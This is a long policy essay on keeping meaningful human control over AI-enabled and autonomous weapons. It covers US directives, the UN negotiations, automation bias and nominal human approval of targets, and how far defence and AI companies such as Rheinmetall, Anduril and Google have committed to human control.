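The four standards could well lead to similar conclusions about the radar trucks, though much would depend on the details. They differ over weapons that target people. The ICRC and the campaigners want to ban such weapons. The Department of Defense also treats them as a more serious case, since it limits some of its exemptions to weapons that attack equipment, but it only requires a closer review.

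### The argument over a flexible standard

The United States defended the word "appropriate" in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, arguing that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and situation. Requiring a person to approve each shot might be sensible in a city but disastrous on a ship with forty missiles approaching. The United States also argued that an operator can have control over a weapon while exercising very little judgment, for example by reflexively approving every strike that a machine recommends. On this view, the decisions that matter are how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and a commander may think harder about those during planning than an operator who has three seconds to respond to a screen.

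That is a good argument against treating a button as proof of human control, but a weaker one against "meaningful human control", because Article 36 chose the word "meaningful" to exclude the same kind of button-pressing.

In 2023 the Pentagon nevertheless deleted several references to "control" from the directive. An unnamed official told campaigners at a briefing that the term had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act of stopping a weapon. A commander could meet a standard of judgment alone by thinking carefully before launching a weapon that nobody can recall.

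Human Rights Watch also complains that the directive does not make clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. The complaint about who decides is only partly fair, because the directive names the officials who must be satisfied when a weapon goes through senior review. The complaint about the standard itself is harder to answer, because the Pentagon does not discuss its reviews. A flexible standard could become clearer as officials approve some weapons and reject others, much as published court decisions give meaning to "reasonable", but nobody outside the Pentagon can tell what level of judgment has been enough in practice.

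The group also criticizes the directive's reach. It binds only the Defense Department and not, for example, the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones. It also allows weapons exports that pass existing checks, and the United States would lose exclusive control over the weapons it exported.

The 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so Human Rights Watch seems mistaken to worry that the definition covers attacks on the wrong target but not unintended harm to civilians or infrastructure near the right one.

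Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, argues in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026) that the right way to govern military AI is to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable. This approach has the advantage of applying to any technology. But people mostly enforce responsibility after a strike, and the desert example shows how a commander could accept it without understanding the weapon well enough to prevent the harm.

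### Whether the US standard has changed

The January 2023 directive is the latest public version, and its status has been uncertain for most of 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that a January 2026 Defense Department memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

The claim is probably wrong if it means that the directive lost this requirement in January. Human Rights Watch quotes nothing from the memo that repeals the requirement. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders an update of the directive, which would be odd if the directive were no longer in force. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the policy still required reviews of whether weapons were designed to allow for the role of commanders and operators, according to a Spanish-language version of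 its story, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. NDTV reported that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, was also still promising to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

This indirect evidence suggests that the directive remained in force after the January memo, but it does not establish the memo's wording on human judgment. The memo may leave the phrase out, but an omission from a strategy document would not normally repeal a standing directive. Human Rights Watch is more broadly concerned that the memo's priority of adopting AI faster will conflict with the standard in practice, which could happen even if the wording never changes.

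NSPM-11 could change the standard more directly. Besides its provisions on contracts with AI companies, it gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update. The White House wants the new version to account for rapidly improving AI, respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster, with assurance and accountability. The memorandum never mentions "human judgment" and mentions "human oversight" only once, when it accuses America's competitors of having little regard for it.

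Horowitz reads the memorandum's language on the chain of command as broadly continuous with earlier policy, and thinks an update makes sense given how fast the technology is changing. He adds that everything depends on the update's substance. The memorandum gives some reason for caution about his reading, because its most specific passage on commanders' accountability concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not cover who decides to attack a target.

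No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a detailed news report on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous systems, does not mention one, but this is weak evidence because the report is about something else. The department may also have issued a new version without releasing it publicly. NSPM-11 uses the word "issue", not "publish", and the Pentagon had already revised its targeting manual in April without telling anyone outside the department. Public information therefore does not show what an update changes, or whether it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

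The department is making plans before the question is resolved in public. Vincent reports that it wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. NDTV quotes the revised targeting manual as suggesting that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The 2023 directive already permits such systems if they pass review.

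Vinh Nguyen, Horowitz's co-author on the assessment and a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wants Congress to put the revised rules into law once they exist. That would at least make them public and harder for the department to change by itself.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments disagree about human control, and any international standard would have to come from them. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The United States has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons and argued for voluntary commitments instead. In 2021 it proposed a code of conduct, which Human Rights Watch says won little support.

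In 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements that a set of rules might contain, but not on whether the rules should be binding, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

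The convention's Seventh Review Conference considered the matter in Geneva in November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The figure of 100 is consistent with the 163 states that supported negotiating an instrument, because some of those states may not have wanted it to be binding. Several formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. The delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

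They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding instrument is "still open; it's not closed". The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and Human Rights Watch called the result "pushing the can down the road".

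The decision is progress in one respect, because the experts' task is now to draft an instrument rather than only to identify its elements. But the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028, and any one of them could block agreement under the consensus rule. For now, the existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and each government decides how much human control to require beyond that.

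InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officers think states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this in 1997 when they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could include the bans that campaigners want, and companies in member countries would have to comply. It would not bind the armed forces of the three states that resisted binding rules in Geneva.

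## When human approval is only nominal

Even with a human in the loop, the person who approves a target may not be deciding anything. Suppose the drone crew's screen stops showing video, and the operator sees only a dot on a map, the label "radar vehicle", a confidence score of 0.94 and two buttons. Pressing "approve" launches the missile, while pressing "decline" means she has to justify her choice to a superior who is already asking why her unit is behind. She has approved every target so far today, and she has about twenty seconds before the next dot appears.

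The missile can't launch without her approval, so the armed force and the company that built the screen can both truthfully say that a human approves every strike. But the unit would hit almost the same trucks if her approval weren't required. Her approval is nominal, meaning she lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns (2025) that relying too much on decision-support software can turn a person into a "passive approver" of its recommendations. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" wanted to rule out this kind of approval.

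### What a real decision needs

The operator needs enough time to examine the evidence, and to recheck it if something seems wrong. No single minimum time suits every case, because a transmitter alone in the desert takes less checking than a flat in a crowded building.

She also needs information that doesn't come from the software she is checking, such as live video or a record of the truck's radar signals. The confidence score doesn't qualify, because the software that may have misidentified the truck also produced the score. Even good evidence about one truck doesn't show her the alternatives. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander. A commander shown one building can reject it, but can't pick a building that never appeared on the screen.

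An operator needs to know more than the system's score to understand its errors. Suppose the software flags 94% of radar trucks and wrongly flags only 1% of other vehicles. In an area with 100 radar trucks and 9,900 other vehicles, it will flag 94 radar trucks and 99 other vehicles, so slightly more than half of the vehicles it flags will be the wrong ones. An operator who relies on the 94% figure might expect only six mistakes in every hundred.

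She must also be able to refuse without penalty. If her superiors count approvals, or if a target she declines goes to a colleague who approves it, her right to refuse has little effect.

A decision can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision Ramos made while leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy movement, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between his sources, but he opposes letting it make the decision. His approval was mistaken but not nominal, because he weighed several sources and could have said no.

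### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead an operator to act on bad advice, such as by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a radar truck. It can also lead an operator to overlook something the software hasn't flagged, such as a family in a field next to the target. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject an automated system's advice despite good reason to accept it.

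In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two incidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both incidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The paper describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the error more dangerous.

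The Patriot case shows that an organisation can build deference to the machine into its routine, so that a crew that trusts the machine is following normal procedure. Several things failed together, so the case can't show how much of the harm came from automation bias in the individual operators.

Operators can also cause deaths by trusting software too little. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead. A rule requiring operators to distrust software would therefore not solve the problem.

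Better software may not solve this problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the software correctly identify 500 trucks has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### What experiments have found

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether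 they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology. But the study mainly measured how often people switched, which is not a mistake when the new answer is correct, so it is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

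The later study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, while the public did so in 9.0%.

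Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, raises the estimates to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Bad advice misled cadets much less often than the public, but still about one time in twelve on a task they could check for themselves.

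The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which it treats as algorithm aversion. That interpretation probably overstates how much they distrusted the AI.

The figure covers people who kept their first answer after correct advice. Judging by the number of trials, it probably includes many who were right from the start.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images, each marked as enemy or civilian, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. They then saw one image again without its mark and had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion before they decided whether to fire. The robot warned them that it could be wrong,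 and its advice was random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. In those cases, their accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The participants were not soldiers, and the researchers stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure. The experiments show what can happen when people are unsure and cannot check. The West Point participants had a guide to compare with the aircraft, which may explain part of the difference, although the people and tasks also differed.

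Experiments with Israeli military personnel point the other way. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 personnel and "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. The personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from software, but more detailed information removed the difference (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

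This experiment is the most directly relevant, and it counts against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But people could approve fewer strikes on a computer's advice than on an officer's without examining either carefully. A survey also can't reproduce the pressure of approving targets for weeks during a war. Shereshevsky calls for caution because this is a single study.

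### The dispute over Lavender

The press reports about Lavender, the Israeli system, described approval under that kind of pressure. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quotes on Schneier's site, they said Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza war and many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds each. At that speed, one officer working eight-hour days could approve all 37,000 in about 26 days. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, argues that the people in the loop were "laundering algorithmic decisions".

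The Israeli military disputes this. It called Lavender a database for analysts and said, in a statement carried by Today in the Markets, that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. Kahn and colleagues also think the initial reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

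The public evidence doesn't show how long the approvals took. The original account relied on unnamed officers, and the official reply describes what procedures require, which may differ from what people did under pressure. A lawyer's signature also doesn't show how long the lawyer spent on the file.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, setting the threshold was an important human decision. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level adds more names to the list, and more of them will probably be wrong. But that one decision covers thousands of people. An officer who later approves a single name may have no power to change the threshold and no independent way to tell whether that name is an error.

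### A thousand targets in a day

US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of their campaign in early 2026 (Homeland Security Newswire, *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*). The command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively to combine sensor data and help staff identify targets. On 11 March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, wrote that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", but that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

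One person approving all 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten people working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target, but keeping ten on duty all day would take about thirty people on eight-hour shifts.

That average does not account for work done long before a war, when armed forces usually prepare many of their opening targets. Staff may have spent weeks on the file for an airbase. The average also leaves out targets that approvers review and reject, and it does not reflect the bursts in which new targets tend to arrive. The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions, none of which Central Command has confirmed.

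| Assumption | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One approver, 1,000 targets over 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Ten approvers, 1,000 targets over 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| Ten approvers who reject half of the 2,000 targets they review | 7 minutes |
| Ten approvers, 900 targets approved before the war and 100 new ones over 24 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| The same 100 new targets, all arriving within two hours | 12 minutes |

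The claim of 1,000 targets therefore doesn't show that approval was nominal. Judging that requires knowing how many targets were new, how many people reviewed each one and what those reviewers could see. Even a target prepared in advance needs another review, because civilians may have moved into a building since analysts wrote the file.

Shereshevsky raises a different concern about volume, which he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. In his illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. An approver could properly check each target and find it lawful without anyone asking whether so many attacks were necessary. Shereshevsky presents this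 as a theoretical argument, and says it is unclear whether armies without such software would cause much less destruction in a bitter urban war.

### Whether training, design and staffing can restore control

Defenders of these systems can argue that nominal approval is a management problem, which armed forces can fix with better training, better screens and more people. The West Point results partly support this. But the cadets started with an advantage, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for this but acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference. The cadets' training also hadn't prepared them to disregard a label saying that an adviser was well tested. They switched nearly twice as often when they saw it, although it had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

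Brief training, such as a one-day course, might even make soldiers rely on AI more. In the nine-country study, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, although the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

Interface design can address the lack of independent information more directly. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. For example, a drone crew might have to record what they think the truck is before the software shows its label. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but the task was planning healthy meals. The pause would also use up some of the time the software saves.

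Explanations are a less certain remedy. In the Israeli experiment, more detail made people as willing to approve strikes based on software as strikes based on human intelligence. That is an improvement only if the software's recommendations deserve the extra trust. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. An explanation that comes from the same faulty data as the recommendation also isn't an independent check.

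Companies can help make human approval more than nominal by building screens that show the original video or prevent an operator from approving fifty targets with one click. US policy doesn't clearly require this, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

Adding staff is the simplest way to give each approver more time. If 100 approvers were on duty at all times, they could spend almost two and a half hours on each of 1,000 targets in a day. But armed forces buy this software partly to need fewer people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. An army could assign some of the people it freed up to checking targets, though this would reduce the staff savings. Those people would add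 little if they all looked at the same label. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* argues that verification has to happen at every stage and sometimes needs safeguards beyond the human operator, so a separate team might check a sample of the software's identifications before any reach an approver.

None of these measures gives the operator authority to refuse. Only her commanders can do that, by accepting delays and not treating a low approval rate as poor performance. They could test whether she uses that authority by slipping false targets into exercises and counting how many she declines. This would reveal more than approval records, which show only that she pressed the button.

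## What defence and AI companies have promised

The company that makes the drone crew's system could truthfully advertise that a human takes the final decision on every strike, whether the crew studied the radar truck for an hour before firing or an operator pressed "approve" on a dot after twenty seconds. How useful the promise is depends on what it covers and how firmly the company has committed to it.

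### Forms of commitment

The easiest promise to make is a remark by an executive. If a drone maker's chief executive tells a reporter that a human always decides, evidence to the contrary would embarrass the company. But the remark doesn't bind the next chief executive or the army that bought the drone.

A published principle is a written statement by the company as a whole, sometimes in the name of its board. Employees, investors and journalists can quote it to management and may notice if it disappears, although the company can rewrite it at any time. Companies also describe human control on product web pages, which are more specific but are written to sell the product. Tan warns that defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms will win the contract.

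A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product. A drone maker's policy, for example, might forbid any attack that an operator has not approved. Such a policy at least applies to the people who will use the drone, but the company usually writes it alone and can amend it or grant exceptions. The company may also never learn of a breach.

A contract clause binds both sides, so neither can change it without the other's consent. If the army broke the clause, the company could sue or stop supplying updates. But outsiders seldom see the text, and a government that dislikes a clause can look for a supplier that won't ask for it.

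A technical lock is built into the product. For example, a warhead might arm only after it receives a signal for that particular target from the operator's console. The crew can't ignore a lock as they could a policy, but whoever controls the software can remove it.

A more binding commitment can cover less. The lock on the warhead would stop the drone from attacking by itself, but it would not stop software from wrongly labelling the truck an hour earlier. An executive may say that a promise covers everything the company makes, but the remark binds nobody. It therefore helps to ask which step of the kill chain a commitment covers, what it exempts, who can change it and who can enforce it.

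### Rheinmetall's blanket promise

In June 2026, Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, made one of the industry's broadest promises. He said that the company doesn't make "a single system" in which a human does not take the final decision, and that there is always a "human in the loop". He called this Rheinmetall's ethical approach. The Austrian newspaper Kurier reported the remarks in *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz*, based on an interview he gave to the news agency Deutsche Presse-Agentur at Eurosatory, an arms fair near Paris. StratPost's English version, *Rheinmetall CEO Urges Human Control of AI Weapons*, matches it closely, but both relay the same agency report, so neither confirms the other.

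Papperger's promise covers the decision to use force, which is part of the "target" and "engage" steps of the kill chain. Software could still find, identify and track targets. He stated no exemptions, which does not seem right.

Rheinmetall's StrikeShield system protects armoured vehicles from rockets and missiles. It detects an incoming projectile and, according to Rheinmetall, destroys it "instantly", just before it hits. The company's brochure says this happens "in milliseconds" and that StrikeShield is already in serial production and active deployment. Nobody can approve or stop a particular shot in that time, so the crew's last real decision is to switch the system on.

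Papperger may count switching StrikeShield on as the final decision. He may also have been thinking only of weapons that attack people or vehicles, not devices that destroy rockets. Either reading would be reasonable, and the US directive makes a similar exception for defensive weapons such as a ship's close-in gun. But "not a single system" allows no exceptions, so someone who hears the promise cannot know that it excludes StrikeShield, or which other products it might exclude.

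The company's Skyranger 30 HEL, another air-defence system, is less clearly an exception. Janes, a defence publisher, reported in 2022 that it watches the airspace autonomously and selects whichever of its cannon, missiles and laser is best for engaging a target. A system that selects the weapon does not necessarily select the target, and the operator may still give the order to fire.

The promise is easier to examine for the FV-014, a drone of about 20 kilograms that circles over an area, watches for targets and then dives into one. Rheinmetall's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026), a press release from the week of the interview, says one operator can control several FV-014s as a swarm while "maintaining constant human-in-the-loop control". Automated routines help with navigation and target detection.

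Rheinmetall's product page, *Loitering Munition System FV-014*, describes a larger role for the software, with automated routines running through "the entire chain of action", including identifying, ranking and attacking targets. These statements are compatible if the operator approves a target and the drone then attacks it by itself. Under US policy, such a drone would be semi-autonomous. But "constant" control doesn't specify how closely the operator examines a target the software has ranked first.

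The same page lists a range of up to 100 kilometres for the FV-014, but a data link that reaches only 60. A drone that flew straight out and used its full 70 minutes to cover 100 kilometres would spend about the last 28 minutes beyond the reach of the link, when the operator could neither approve a target nor abort. The 100 kilometres might describe a winding route that stays within reach of the ground station, or another aircraft might relay the signal. Otherwise, the promise to keep a human in the loop holds only while the customer keeps the drone within 60 kilometres.

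Swarms also divide the operator's attention. In August 2026 Rheinmetall announced that it had launched the drone from a container that holds up to 18. In the announcement, carried by EDR Magazine, the company says the drone's 70-minute flight time gives the operator "sufficient time" to find targets, choose between them and decide whether to attack. That seems plausible for one drone. If one operator had to manage all 18 at once, each drone would get less than four minutes of attention, and the drones would probably not find their targets at evenly spaced times. Rheinmetall says one person can control "multiple" drones but doesn't give a maximum, which would be a useful addition to the promise.

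Papperger's promise is still only a remark, although Rheinmetall has made a more formal statement about other weapons. Its *Statement on controversial weapons and ammunition*, issued in the name of the Executive Board, says that neither the company nor its subsidiaries and joint ventures develop, produce or distribute anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or ammunition containing depleted uranium. It adds that they do not intend to do so in future, but the list does not include autonomous weapons.

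The list may omit autonomous weapons because it mostly repeats treaty bans, and no treaty bans them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the list includes depleted uranium ammunition, which no treaty specifically bans either. A more practical obstacle may be that an entry for autonomous weapons would need a definition that accounts for StrikeShield. The wording "we do not make weapons that select and attack people or crewed vehicles without an operator's approval of the target" might be narrow enough to be true. It would sound less impressive than what Papperger said, but outsiders could hold the company to it.

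For now, Papperger or his successor can change the promise at will, and no outsider can enforce it. Rheinmetall's customers could enforce it if it were written into their contracts. In April 2026 the company signed a framework agreement worth billions of euros to supply the FV-014 to the German armed forces, but its announcement mentions no clause on human control. Papperger thinks an ethics council or a UN resolution should set the rules, not companies or individuals. He also acknowledged that leaving the decision to AI is already technically possible, but said that Rheinmetall and its NATO customers don't want to, which makes the restriction a choice that both sides could revisit.

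### Anduril and the customer's policy

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, argues that companies should not make this kind of promise. In March 2026 he said that decisions about whom a defence company works with, and how, should stay "in the hands of the people", by which he means elected leaders and the law. In his view, companies that go beyond what the law requires are replacing democracy with rule by corporate executives. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports the remarks, which he made in an interview with the *New York Post*.

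He had been blunter the previous December on *Fox News Sunday*, where he said there was "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if it let someone claim that they never let a robot decide who lives and who dies. Papperger would claim something close to that six months later. The quotation appears in a repost of a press report by Mission Everywhere (2025) and, at greater length, on the aggregator Briefly, but neither is as good a source as a transcript.

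The Hoover Institution (2026) published a full transcript of a public conversation that Luckey had in May 2026. He said that "autonomy integrated everywhere" was the only way to build a much larger US Navy. He was talking mostly about crews, since he wants a destroyer to sail with 50 people instead of a thousand. But he also defended machines that recognise targets. He said he would bet his life that software could tell a Chinese destroyer from a fishing boat every time, because the two differ in heat, outline, radio emissions and wake. Few objects are as distinctive as a destroyer, so this is an easy case. His bet would be much riskier for a civilian truck that an army has borrowed.

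Luckey did not promise in that conversation that a human would approve attacks. He said that listeners who didn't trust him should ask the military units that write the doctrine for these weapons, and pointed out that he makes billions from selling them. This was candid and consistent with his view that governments should set the limits. It also means that Anduril's commitment depends mostly on its customer's rules. For American sales, those rules are in Directive 3000.09, so if the Pentagon loosens the directive, it also loosens the limit on what Anduril may sell to it.

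One part of Anduril's business fits this position badly. Luckey calls Anduril a "product company", which decides what to build and how, spends its own money on it, and then offers the result to the government. He said it put $900 million of its own money into the Fury, an uncrewed fighter jet that the US Air Force is now flying. A company that works this way makes many of the choices about control before any official has asked for anything. Once it has built a weapon with an autonomous mode, the government can still refuse to buy the weapon or to use that mode.

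Anduril also stays more involved with its products in the field than many suppliers do. Luckey said it sends staff to war zones, where they change features on the spot, and that it had more people in the Middle East in May than before the fighting there began. Anduril might learn from them how soldiers use its weapons, which would help it enforce a commitment if it wanted to make one.

Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, sounds more cautious. In *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025), he presents AI as a way to help people make better decisions by sorting through large amounts of information. A blog post by the vendor Radom, *Brian Schimpf Discusses How AI and Automation Are Transforming Military Strategies*, quotes him as wanting "humans accountable for what happens in war". Accountability is a weaker requirement than approval, because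 a commander can be held accountable afterwards for a drone that chose all its own targets.

Descriptions of Anduril's products other than the Altius drone also vary. Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* says that the company's Lattice software sometimes "acts autonomously under human supervision". Mind Matters (2025) quotes a description of another Anduril system that could spend months on a mission without further contact, listening for particular signatures and running, hiding or following depending on what it heard. None of those responses is an attack, but they show how much finding and tracking a machine could do before a person had to make a decision.

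### Drone makers that promise human control

A sponsored article in *The Independent* on behalf of Quantum Systems, a German drone company, uses the campaigners' phrase. The article, Business Reporter's *Autonomy is not intelligence*, says that "meaningful human control remains crucial" and that final responsibility stays in human hands. Business Reporter produced the article, takes sole responsibility for it and lists Quantum Systems as a client, so it is closer to an advertisement than to an interview or a company policy.

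The article is also vague about what the company has promised to do. It says people don't have to operate every function by hand but provide context, judgment and ethical responsibility "when needed", without specifying who decides when that is. If the software decides, it has to detect ambiguity before alerting a person, and a classifier that labels a bus as a radar truck with high confidence would detect none. The article names no product, no exempt category and no one who would enforce the standard. It calls for regulators to draw clear red lines, as Papperger did, but doesn't propose where.

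When Helsing, another German company, announced its HX-2 strike drone in December 2024, it said that a human operator would stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions. The word "or" means that a customer could use the HX-2 with or without human approval of each target and still fit Helsing's description. "Critical decisions" is also ambiguous, since Helsing could treat identifying a target as critical or as routine.

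Shield AI, an American company that makes drones and the software to fly them, offered something closer to a forecast than a promise. Its co-founder Brandon Tseng told the news site TechCrunch in 2024 that the United States would not adopt weapons in which an algorithm makes the final decision to kill, because neither Congress nor anyone else wanted that. This may be his sincere view of what his customers will accept, but it is a claim about American politics, so Shield AI could sell such a weapon without breaking its word.

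### Planning software and older arms makers

Companies that supply decision-support systems can promise human approval more easily, because their software doesn't release weapons. In 2023 Palantir, the American data company behind the Maven Smart System, demonstrated a chatbot for military planners. In the demonstration, an operator learned of enemy equipment nearby, asked the software for ways to attack it and sent the options to a commander for approval. The approval step was built into the product, which is better than a verbal promise, but it came after the software had helped produce every option.

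Scale AI, which sells AI software and data services, wants to go further, according to Tan. It has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". "Execute" could cover anything from moving a surveillance drone to beginning an attack. A promise that a commander approves the agents' plan would guarantee little human control unless it also specified which actions the agents may take without further approval.

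Some established arms makers refer to their customers' standards instead of writing their own. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, says that it follows the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. These principles, which the department adopted in 2020, require, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This requirement covers stopping a weapon but not approving its targets. Adopting the principles has an advantage over a company's own promise because the company can't change them, although the department can.

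A weapon can keep a person closely involved even if its maker has not promised that it will. According to Tan, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone from the American company AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target even after losing their link. Operators still flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Since this describes only how those versions worked and how people flew them, AeroVironment would break no promise if the next version needed less piloting.

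### Google and the general AI companies

General AI companies sell models that customers can use for almost anything, so their commitments usually cover uses rather than products. Google once had the most sweeping commitment. In 2018 it withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Angelo reports that they feared the project could lead to autonomous weapons. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

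Google's pledge was stricter than an oversight commitment because it ruled out building a weapon even if a person had to approve every shot. It was less strict about the earlier steps of the kill chain, since Google said at the same time that it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas. The main purpose of software that sorts drone footage is to recognise objects, and it is debatable whether such software "directly" facilitates injury.

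Google removed the list in February 2025. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they don't exclude weapons. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the revision in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

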